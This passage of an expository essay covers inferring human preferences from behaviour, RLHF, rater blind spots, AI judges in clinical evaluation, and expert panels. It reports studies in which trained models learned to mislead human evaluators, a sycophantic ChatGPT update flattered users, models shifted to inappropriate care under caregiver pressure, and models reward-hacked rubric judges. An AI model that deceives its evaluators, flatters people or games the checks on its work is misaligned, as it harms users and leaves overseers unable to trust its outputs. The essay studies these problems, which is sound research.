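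A middle position is that the right answer is what a person would choose if they were informed and had time to think. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, similarly describe departures from rationality as actions people would not take if they could fully assess the consequences. By this standard, asking for antibiotics for a cold is a mistake if the patient would drop the request on learning that antibiotics don't work against viruses, but may not be if they would still want them. This seems the most sensible of the three positions, but testing it requires informing people without steering them.

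Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, came close to directly testing whether people's choices can be mistaken. They asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, had them choose between lotteries, and then showed them where their choices broke the rules they had picked. People could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone. Many changed their choices to fit the rules. The experiment also included reversed versions of the rules to check whether people would accept any rule. People accepted the reversed rules 10% of the time, compared with 85% for the real ones.

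The result does not hold for every rule. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the six rules separately and found that people treated violations as mistakes for only two of them. The first is that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. The second is that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on whether an irrelevant third is available. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the finding for the second rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out.

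*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) used a similar procedure with 596 Cornell students making hypothetical retirement investments. After seeing their inconsistencies, the students on average made choices that fitted almost all the rules better. But consistency is only part of being well informed. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the existing approaches all involve some "education" or "preaching". A patient who decides against antibiotics after a doctor's explanation may have learned something, or may just want to please the doctor.

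Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways to spot mistaken choices without teaching anyone, in experiments with more than 4,000 people, and the methods gave conflicting results. Many people turn down small gambles that would pay off on average. The researchers looked for the same pattern in similar tasks that involved no risk and had a known best answer, and this comparison implied that the caution was a mistake. People's reported confidence implied instead that a lack of caution was the mistake. But low confidence was a poor guide, because people often meant only that they didn't know whether they would be lucky. Checking whether people had misunderstood the options did not count the caution as a mistake, but this check missed many plain errors in the risk-free tasks. So we can test for a specific misunderstanding, such as a false belief about viruses, but we don't yet have a reliable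 general test for mistaken choices.

### Why a complete record of behaviour is not enough

These experiments gave people information or asked them questions. A model trained on past decisions usually has only the decisions, and people with very different interests can make the same ones. Someone who keeps sweets at home and eats them may like having them there. But Kőszegi and Rabin raise the possibility that such a person would be happier without sweets and never gets rid of them because that would mean admitting they can't resist.

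In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano removes the practical obstacles to inferring what a person wants. He assumes unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible series of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants, and he considers even this easy version far from solved.

Developers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a doctor would reproduce the doctor's mistakes. To do better than the doctor, a system has to separate what the doctor was trying to do from what went wrong, so it needs a model of the doctor's errors. Christiano writes that this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". More accurate predictions can't provide the error model, because the same behaviour fits different accounts of the doctor's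 aims and mistakes.

Simple error models work in narrow settings. Goldberg's formulas in effect treated each psychologist's deviations from a weighted sum as mistakes, and were more accurate than the psychologists. Christiano thinks such models can be good enough for driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company, where human errors are more than random noise.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They describe a person with two objects. A reward function *R* gives a score to each action in each situation, and represents what the person wants. A planner *p* turns wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The person's policy π lists what they do in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the behaviour if

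p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can always produce π whatever the reward.

A doctor might prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, even though they have no effect on viruses. A colleague might offer the first two explanations in the table. The other three are Armstrong and Mindermann's, and they fit any behaviour.

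| What the doctor wants | How the doctor pursues it | What a system serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To cure patients | Sensibly, but in the false belief that antibiotics work on viruses | Stop prescribing them for viruses |
| To reassure patients | Sensibly, with true beliefs | Keep prescribing, or reassure patients in another way |
| To do exactly what this doctor does | Perfectly | Keep prescribing |
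| To avoid doing what this doctor does | By always choosing the worst action for that goal | Anything the doctor would not do |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Nothing in particular |

The last three look absurd, and we usually exclude absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The programs for the three absurd pairs are only slightly longer than the shortest program for the behaviour, which puts these pairs among the simplest explanations available. To get the perfectly rational doctor, for example, we add an instruction to score 1 for whatever the doctor does and 0 for everything else, and another to pick the action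 with the highest score.

We can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite either. If we reverse both the goal and the planner that chooses actions for it, the behaviour stays the same. A doctor who wants to cure patients but holds a false belief about antibiotics behaves exactly like one who holds the same belief, wants patients to stay ill and always chooses whatever seems worst for that aim. The second description is only slightly more complex than the first, since it adds little more than two minus signs.

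Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanations people find reasonable are more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that reasonable explanations must specify the exact size of many biases and settle points on which people and cultures disagree. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short. Neither point removes the problem of the reversed doctor, who is about as simple as the real one even if the conjecture is false.

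More observation would not help, since the theorem holds even with a complete record. Suppose the doctor reads a leaflet about viruses and stops prescribing antibiotics for them. The leaflet may have corrected a false belief, or the doctor may have known the facts all along, prescribed antibiotics to reassure patients, and stopped out of worry that colleagues who had read the leaflet would notice.

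### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge one another's aims every day and often agree, so they must rely on something besides behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann say they rely on normative assumptions, which are shared beliefs about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. They compare their result to Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

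The assumptions can be modest. Kőszegi and Rabin start with a setting where the goal is obvious, use it to find a mistaken belief, and then use that belief to work out a less obvious preference. Someone has just seen a coin land heads three times. They can take a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, or one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. They choose the second, which pays $2.50 less on average if the coin is fair. If they only want to win as much money as possible, they must think the chance of tails is above about 54%, so they seem to believe that tails is due.

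We now offer the same person a choice between two bets. The first gives four apples for heads and four oranges for tails, and the second gives five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. They have again just seen three heads, and they pick the first bet, which gives less fruit. Since they expect tails, they must prefer oranges. We could test the doctor's belief in the same way, by offering a bet on whether antibiotics shorten colds. A doctor who bets that they do probably has a false belief, while one who bets that they don't but still prescribes them has some other reason.

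In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two such assumptions on simulated people who moved around a grid towards squares they valued. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network had to infer how each person planned and which squares they wanted to reach. One version was first trained on 7,000 tasks with known goals. Another had no known goals but started from a planner trained to act optimally, on the assumption that people are fairly competent.

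Shah and colleagues scored each inferred goal by the share of the available reward that someone pursuing it would collect. The version with known goals scored 90% on average and the version that assumed competence scored 86%. With neither assumption, the network learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, scoring 3%, or slightly below zero with a different training method. But this network was the best at predicting what people would do after the grid's walls had moved. For a simulated person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, compared with 64% for the version that assumed competence.

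These were simple tasks with simulated people, and Shah and colleagues point out that their methods also need each person to have the same biases across many tasks, which real people may not. The neural network also introduced error. With an exact model of a perfect planner, they recovered goals worth 98% of the reward, compared with about 87% with the learned models.

Later work has found more cases in which an assumption about people lets us infer their beliefs or goals from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study that inferred what professional tennis players believe about where to serve, which was possible because we can safely assume that they want to win. If we assume that someone is acting rationally, watching them in sufficiently different environments can also narrow down their goals. Even a known bias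 can help us infer what someone wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their path reveals nothing about the rewards, while an over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger one.

The assumptions have to be fairly specific, though. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that watching someone gradually learn to act well generally reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. To learn how much they prefer it, we need a further assumption about how they choose among worse options. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave language models known preferences to follow, then estimated both preferences and errors from their choices. Estimating both together predicted new choices better than estimating either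 alone. This is encouraging, but the simulated grids are a reason not to treat better prediction as proof that the estimated preferences are the real ones.

If an assumption is wrong, the behaviour may not reveal it. Rawat and Rust call one of the standard assumptions in their field, that we know the reward for one action in every situation, "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong rewards can fit behaviour perfectly and then make wrong predictions when conditions change. Assuming that the doctor is competent carries a similar risk. Antibiotics are a poor way to cure a virus but can be a good way to reassure a patient, so a system built on that assumption will tend to infer that the doctor wants to reassure. If the doctor instead falsely believes that antibiotics cure viruses, the system will have treated an error as a goal, and it may go on prescribing them when the doctor would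 have wanted to know that they don't work.

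## Language models trained and tested on human preferences

Companies that build chatbots infer what people want largely from how people choose between answers. A rater may choose an answer because of a false belief, just as a doctor may prescribe a drug because of one, and the usual training procedure cannot separate such choices from well-informed ones.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

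Researchers call this approach preference learning. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it in three steps. First, developers take a language model that can follow instructions. Next, they collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

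To check the result, developers often show people one answer from the new model and one from an older model and ask which is better. They may also use a model of people's preferences to compare the answers, which is cheaper.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. The standard formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% will choose A. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *RewardBench 2* that the fitting procedure is designed to reduce log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) for each recorded choice. This value shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows. The formula does not account for whether the chosen answer was true.

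Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the dose of a drug. Answer A confidently gives the wrong dose, and answer B gives the right one with a caution. The raters can't check the dose, and 70% of them prefer A. The best-fitting reward model then scores A higher than B by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. This difference predicts the raters' 70% preference exactly, so a held-out test on more of their choices would show no error. Training then makes the language model more likely to give answer A. When similar raters compare the new model with an old one that answers B, they prefer the new model 70% of the time, and the developers record an improvement.

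If the raters' mistakes are random, they cancel out, as the blunders of weak chess players did. When 60% of raters choose the right answer, B, it leads by about 0.41, and training favours it.

### What changes when a model searches for high scores

A model trained to imitate people repeats their mistakes. One trained on a reward can also make new ones, because training favours whichever of its possible answers score best, including answers no rater would have thought of.

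Developers usually restrain this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r ÷ β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model gave the wrong dose once in 1,000 answers and the right dose otherwise. With β at 0.1, A's lead of 0.85, which reflects only a moderate preference among the raters, multiplies its odds by about 4,800, and the trained model gives the wrong dose 83% of the time.

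Search also makes earlier measurements of the raters unreliable. Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem, and raters wrongly approve 5% of its attempts. A test on ordinary attempts would show that the raters catch 95% of errors. But if the model makes 64 independent attempts and a developer keeps the one the raters like best, the chance that at least one attempt fools them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%.

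Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in 2023 using a second, "gold" reward model as the standard of quality. According to the summary in *RubricArmor* (2026), training against a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from the gold model.

### What raters overlook

These effects would matter less if raters reliably noticed false statements. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined this with 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models. One group of online workers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, and another group checked it for ten kinds of error.

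Hosking and colleagues then fitted a formula to predict the quality ratings from the errors. Refusing to answer lowered a text's rating the most, much more than factual errors or misrepresenting information in the request. A reward model fitted to such ratings would penalise a refusal more heavily than a false statement, so a language model would usually score better by guessing than by refusing when the answer is uncertain.

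The workers also had trouble marking the errors. The researchers sometimes paired a text with the wrong request. This should have made the text look irrelevant, but the workers also marked it as less factual. Their instructions had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it influence their answers to the detailed questions.

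In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in an assertive or a cautious tone. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their findings with the workers'. The workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. Assertive texts also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, although this doesn't establish whether the tone raised the ratings.

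The researchers used their own checks as the reference standard and acknowledge that these were not strictly unbiased. The workers were not specialists, and the models are now several generations old. The finding about raters should still hold, since it concerns what people notice when they read quickly. Hosking and colleagues had only preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive, mainly from one model, Llama 2.

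### Did training on feedback make errors more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known answers to test what happens when human judgement is used both to train and to evaluate a model (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). They distinguish the reward developers want (whether the answer is correct), the reward people give when judging the answer in limited time, and the reward used in training, which imitates people's judgements. A weakness in people's judgement passes into the training reward, and a model that exploits that weakness may then fool people.

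Wen and colleagues tested a language model on two tasks. In one, it answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program. Both groups judged outputs from the same model before and after training, without knowing which was which.

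| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | Wrong outputs people accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward fitted to ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward fitted to general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

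Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, yet they often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correct answers, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the training reward caused the problem.

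Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, wrote that Wen has defended the setup as realistic, but the commenter was not persuaded.

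The criticism is about how the models came to write misleading answers, and it doesn't undermine the observation that people accepted more of the wrong answers from the trained models. So the study is still some evidence that optimising against a flawed reward can produce errors that careful readers miss. We should not use its figures as estimates of what ordinary training does, particularly since Chandna and colleagues did not reproduce the result of the one experiment they repeated. The programming reward was also a crude substitute for human judgement, because any program that passed two easy tests got full marks.

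### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Better evidence that the problem occurs in practice comes from ChatGPT, which has a very large number of users. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

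OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, "generally looked good". The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the existing version. The results seemed to show that people liked the update. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI trusted the good scores over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

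The update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's A/B tests also use these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If people tend to give a thumbs-up when a model agrees with them, training makes the model more agreeable, and the change then appears as an improvement in the tests.

The account doesn't show that the buttons alone caused the problem. OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

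OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see from early use that something was wrong. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns from hands-on testing block a launch even when the scores were good. It had already said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still the users' own judgement, but they form it after seeing the results of the advice.

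Newer models still change their answers under pressure from users. For *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines in which a caregiver asks about an older parent, a child or an animal. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in all three areas of care. In some conversations, the caregiver pressed for a worse treatment than the guidelines support. Models moved from appropriate to inappropriate care more often under this pressure than in neutral conversations of the same length, by 10 to 51 percentage points depending on the model.

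When a caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to inappropriate care in 7% of cases in its first reply, 42% after one more exchange, and 70% after five turns. A test of single answers would have missed most of these switches. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, used the guideline passages to judge whether the care was appropriate, and two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. The study did not investigate which part of the models' training caused the switching.

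### How developers validate AI judges

Studies of this size depend on AI judges, because few teams can pay doctors to read thousands of conversations. To validate a judge, researchers usually have experts grade a sample of outputs against written criteria, then compare the experts' grades with the judge's. The judge passes if it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with one another. Goldfarb and colleagues used this standard for AI answers about the news.

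In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gathered 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given, across seven studies, to answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then asked leading language models to grade the same answers with the published rubrics, which are lists of criteria for awarding points.

| Clinical task | Physicians' agreement with one another | Best agreement between a leading model and physicians |
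|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in published case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Reasoning in teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

No single model matched the physicians on every task. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68% of answers, while GPT-5 and Claude agreed on only 28 to 30%. Buckley and colleagues then tuned a smaller model, PrecepTron, on 2 to 46 physician-graded cases per task. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another. When Buckley and colleagues used it to regrade the answers from five well-known studies, it reproduced the main findings of all five.

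This result is useful for applying one panel's standards to thousands of new answers. It doesn't show whether the original panels were right, because PrecepTron was trained to grade as physicians had. Buckley and colleagues say its generous score in one doubtful case may reflect those physicians' leniency.

Buckley and colleagues also used PrecepTron to find a possible weakness in the rubrics. They gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of case reports that usually exceed 1,000 words. GPT-5 still got credit for 42% of the cases when the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, but only 12% when it had to come first. They suggest that some rubrics reward good guesses more than clinical reasoning. A judge that applied such a rubric exactly as physicians do would give the same credit.

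Some teams use AI judges without having human experts check them. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, cite a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges. Thirteen did not validate the judges with human experts, and the others used a median of three experts. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, chose judges for a dental hygiene tutor by comparing them with other AI judges. The model Claude had written both the tutor's training examples and the reference answers, and no dental hygienist had checked them. DeShong and colleagues present this method only as a way to shortlist judges before experts grade anything, and they warn that judges can agree with one another and still be inaccurate.

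### Notes with a missing fact

A high agreement rate can hide the mistakes that matter most, as with the FDA's two tests that had the same overall agreement. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example of a judge that agrees with clinicians on 95 of 100 medical notes but passes all five unsafe ones. They also describe a real evaluation of a paediatric system, in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. When the judges had to choose pass or fail, they passed 89 to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

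AI judges seem especially poor at noticing what is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied judges of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error, so they knew which note was worse without asking the judge or an expert. The error was a removed fact in 293 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202.

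Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge, which could read both the transcript and the note. When the error was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed note below the intact one 79 to 94% of the time, counting half of the ties. When a fact was missing, they did so 50 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In practice a judge sees only one note. Under that condition, the best-performing version flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the intact ones. The judge that Fox and colleagues use in their commercial work had the same weakness.

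The paper explains that omissions are hard for the judge to catch because they leave no text to check. Telling the judge to look for missing information, or asking it eight times, made little difference. It helped to have the judge list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. One version of this method caught only 37% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6% of the intact notes.

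The eight versions all used one family of models, with extended reasoning turned off to keep costs realistic, but the fact-listing judge that caught 37% was allowed some reasoning. A judge from a second family showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, but one version of it caught about 20% of the single notes with a missing fact and raised false alarms on less than 4%. Stronger settings may therefore narrow the gap, and human reviewers may not have it at all. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

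Fox and colleagues first considered using notes written by clinicians as the answer key. When they compared 98 such notes from two public collections with the transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other, and missing facts were the most common kind. A scribe that recorded everything correctly would have been marked down against those notes. The replacement key still involved opinion, because language models extracted the facts from the transcripts. However, the models recovered 646 of 650 facts in consultations where the researchers already had a list.

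### When a judge's scores choose or train a system

A judge that only reports on a system does limited harm if it misses something. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that this changes once its scores decide which version of a system goes live or how a model learns, because the judge is then part of the treatment it was supposed to evaluate. In their example, a scribe leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge doesn't detect the omission and the hospital keeps whichever version scores highest, such omissions may become more common while the scores improve. This can happen without retraining a model, because a team that tries many prompts and keeps the best-scoring one is also selecting for whatever the judge scores highly.

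The judges in Fox and colleagues' study usually noticed false statements but rarely noticed missing ones. This suggests that a scribe might drift toward leaving out uncertain statements, since doing so could raise its score.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, and an AI judge decided which criteria an answer met. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models also graded the answers, but its grades were not used in training.

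The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria when grading answers from the untrained model. During training, the weak judge's scores rose steeply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Early on, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, and this share reached 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21%. The initial agreement rate did not predict the weak judge's later disagreement with the panel, because it was measured on answers that had not yet been optimised to satisfy the judge.

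The rubrics were also incomplete, which the stronger judge did not fix. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers to the untrained model's on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the points in the rubrics were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, because it is much harder to list everything an answer should avoid. Training here favoured longer answers with more claims, the opposite of what the judges of medical notes would encourage.

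Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted of models, so it may share errors with the judges. They also did only one training run in each setting. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) likewise measures the problem as the gap between the training judge and a stronger judge, and notes that the stronger judge is not ground truth. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting known biases in a judge, so they knew in advance which rewards were undeserved. Models trained with that judge did exploit the planted biases.

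Abou Mrad and colleagues describe another study, with a reference standard closer to clinical opinion. A medical chatbot earned points during training for each item on a rubric. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call an ambulance, and make up the lost points with additional advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

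When a judge has helped to choose or train a system, one proposal is to compare that system with the version it would replace, on cases that nobody used in development. The assessors would not know which system wrote which answer or how the judge scored it. The benefits and drawbacks of this approach still need testing.

### The case for preferences and how far it reaches

Preferences are often the best available evidence of whether an answer is good. No answer key exists for a letter of condolence or a clear explanation of a mortgage, and the person who asked is usually the best judge of whether the answer helped. People can also recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so training on their choices can produce a model that writes better than they do. A written standard for good answers would also be a human judgement, and it would probably leave more out.

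Models also no longer have to learn from preferences alone. Lambert describes a separate stage of training for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Preference training then mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Better judges also help. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, it kept improving on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the model's performance peaked partway through training, and it then lost a quarter of its gain.

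This defence of using preferences is convincing for style and taste, but weaker for medical questions, which have right answers that no program can check and that a hurried rater may not know. For these questions, a judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is as good a substitute for them as we could expect, but it provides no independent evidence that they are right.

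Developers can also test reward models on answers that someone has checked for correctness. RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, gives a reward model four answers to each prompt, usually one right and three wrong, and counts how often it scores the right one highest. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They chose this format partly because tests based on people's or models' preferences are subjective. Their correctness checks vary considerably in how much they depend on human or model opinion.

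| Part of the benchmark | Prompts | How the builders decided which answers were right | What the label depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged each answer separately, and the builders kept it if the models agreed | Model opinion, with human spot checks |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u | 160 | A program checked the instruction, and people checked that the answer was otherwise sound | Mostly a fact about the text |
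| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote, then a manual check of every example | Human checking of answers that can be worked out |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied rubrics, and people checked every example | Opinion about what a model should refuse |
| Staying on topic | 495 | The builders had a model alter the prompt to produce off-topic answers | How the builders produced the answer |
| Questions with several right answers | 102 | People wrote and checked the examples with help from AI | Mostly simple facts |

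The program that checks for a forbidden letter does not depend on anyone's opinion. The mathematics labels are nearly as independent, because a person who doubts one can redo the calculation. The factuality labels are not, although factual errors are the ones that raters tend to overlook. If the two models that supplied those labels make the same factual error, the benchmark can record a wrong answer as correct. It then gives a point to a reward model that makes the same error and withholds it from one that judges the answer correctly. Keeping only the answers on which the two models agreed removes many careless errors, but it also removes some of the cases where the truth is hardest to establish.

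The highest-scoring reward model in the 2025 results got 98% for staying on topic, 97% for safety and 85% for factuality, but 78% for mathematics and 66% for precise instructions. It did worst on the two parts with the most independent checks. Those parts may be harder, so the difference does not measure how much shared opinion raises the other scores.

RewardBench 2 also uses a fixed set of answers, which nobody wrote to exploit the reward model being tested. Malik and colleagues found that scores on it correlated strongly with how useful a reward model was for picking the best of several finished answers. The scores predicted training results less well. Those results could fall significantly if the reward model and the language model came from different model families, so the highest-scoring reward model was not always the best one to train with.

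## Expert panels and the errors they leave in place

Developers who doubt a single expert's labels usually ask more experts. An adjudication panel of experts settles each label by vote or discussion, and its labels are often better than those of any member working alone. But a panel can correct a mistake only if at least one member notices it. Many studies also send the panel only the cases on which the model and the first expert disagreed, so the panel never sees the mistakes they share.

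### Four kinds of panel

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three common ways to settle disagreements between experts. Three or more experts can label each case independently and take the majority answer. Two experts can label each case and let a senior colleague decide where they differ. Or several experts can label the cases independently and then discuss the disputed ones until they agree. Some researchers also give the panel information that the model doesn't have, such as the patient's history or other test results.

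| Design | Errors it removes | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slips by a minority of members | Anything most members miss, even if one member saw it |
| Senior arbiter | Slips by one of the two readers, if the arbiter recognises them | Mistakes that both readers make, and the arbiter's own habits |
| Discussion until agreement | Slips, misses that one member can point out to the others, and differences over definitions | Mistakes that every member makes, or that a persuasive member talks the others into |
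| Panel with more information | Mistakes caused by what the model's input doesn't show | Errors in the added information, and habits of judgement that members share |

Extra information helps only if it reaches the panel intact. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 medical studies in which experts combined several test results into a diagnosis. Most panels had two or three members. They usually worked from written summaries, and only nine studies also gave them original results, such as X-ray images. A panel that saw only a summary could not have found a shadow on an X-ray that the summary's writer had overlooked.

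Only 29 of the 81 studies explained how they handled disagreements, so readers often can't tell which errors a panel could have removed. *The LEADING guideline* (2025) sets reporting standards for such panels.

### What three eye specialists gained by talking

Krause and colleagues studied photographs of the retina, which doctors grade on a five-step scale for damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs alone, then discussed every photograph they disagreed on. Their final grades put 210 photographs at moderate damage or worse. Working alone, each specialist had found between 74% and 82% of these, and a majority vote would have found 88%. Discussion added 25 photographs that the vote would have missed, including 22 in which the majority had seen no disease. It also removed ten that the vote would have included.

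Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote found 84% of the 210. A retina specialist then examined the 193 photographs on which this vote differed from the final grades. The most common causes of the differences were missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and marks from dust or the lens. Discussion helped because a second look at the same photograph can correct such mistakes.

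However, these percentages all compare the graders with the specialists' own later consensus. The specialists never discussed photographs that all three had wrongly passed as healthy, so those are not among the 210. If there were 20 such photographs, the specialists' vote would have found 185 of 230, or 80%. Some of the improvement also came from agreeing on tighter definitions, for example of where moderate damage becomes severe. Tighter definitions make labels more consistent, but another panel could reasonably have set that boundary elsewhere.

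The discussed grades were still useful for judging models. An earlier model had an AUC of 0.952 against the specialists' vote and 0.942 against their final grades, while an improved model scored 0.986 against both. The vote therefore understated the improvement, possibly because the earlier model worked from low-resolution images and missed some of the same tiny lesions as the hurried readers. Krause and colleagues used discussed grades for only 0.2% of the development images, to tune the model's settings, and left the rest with their original labels.

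### Two panels reading the same X-rays

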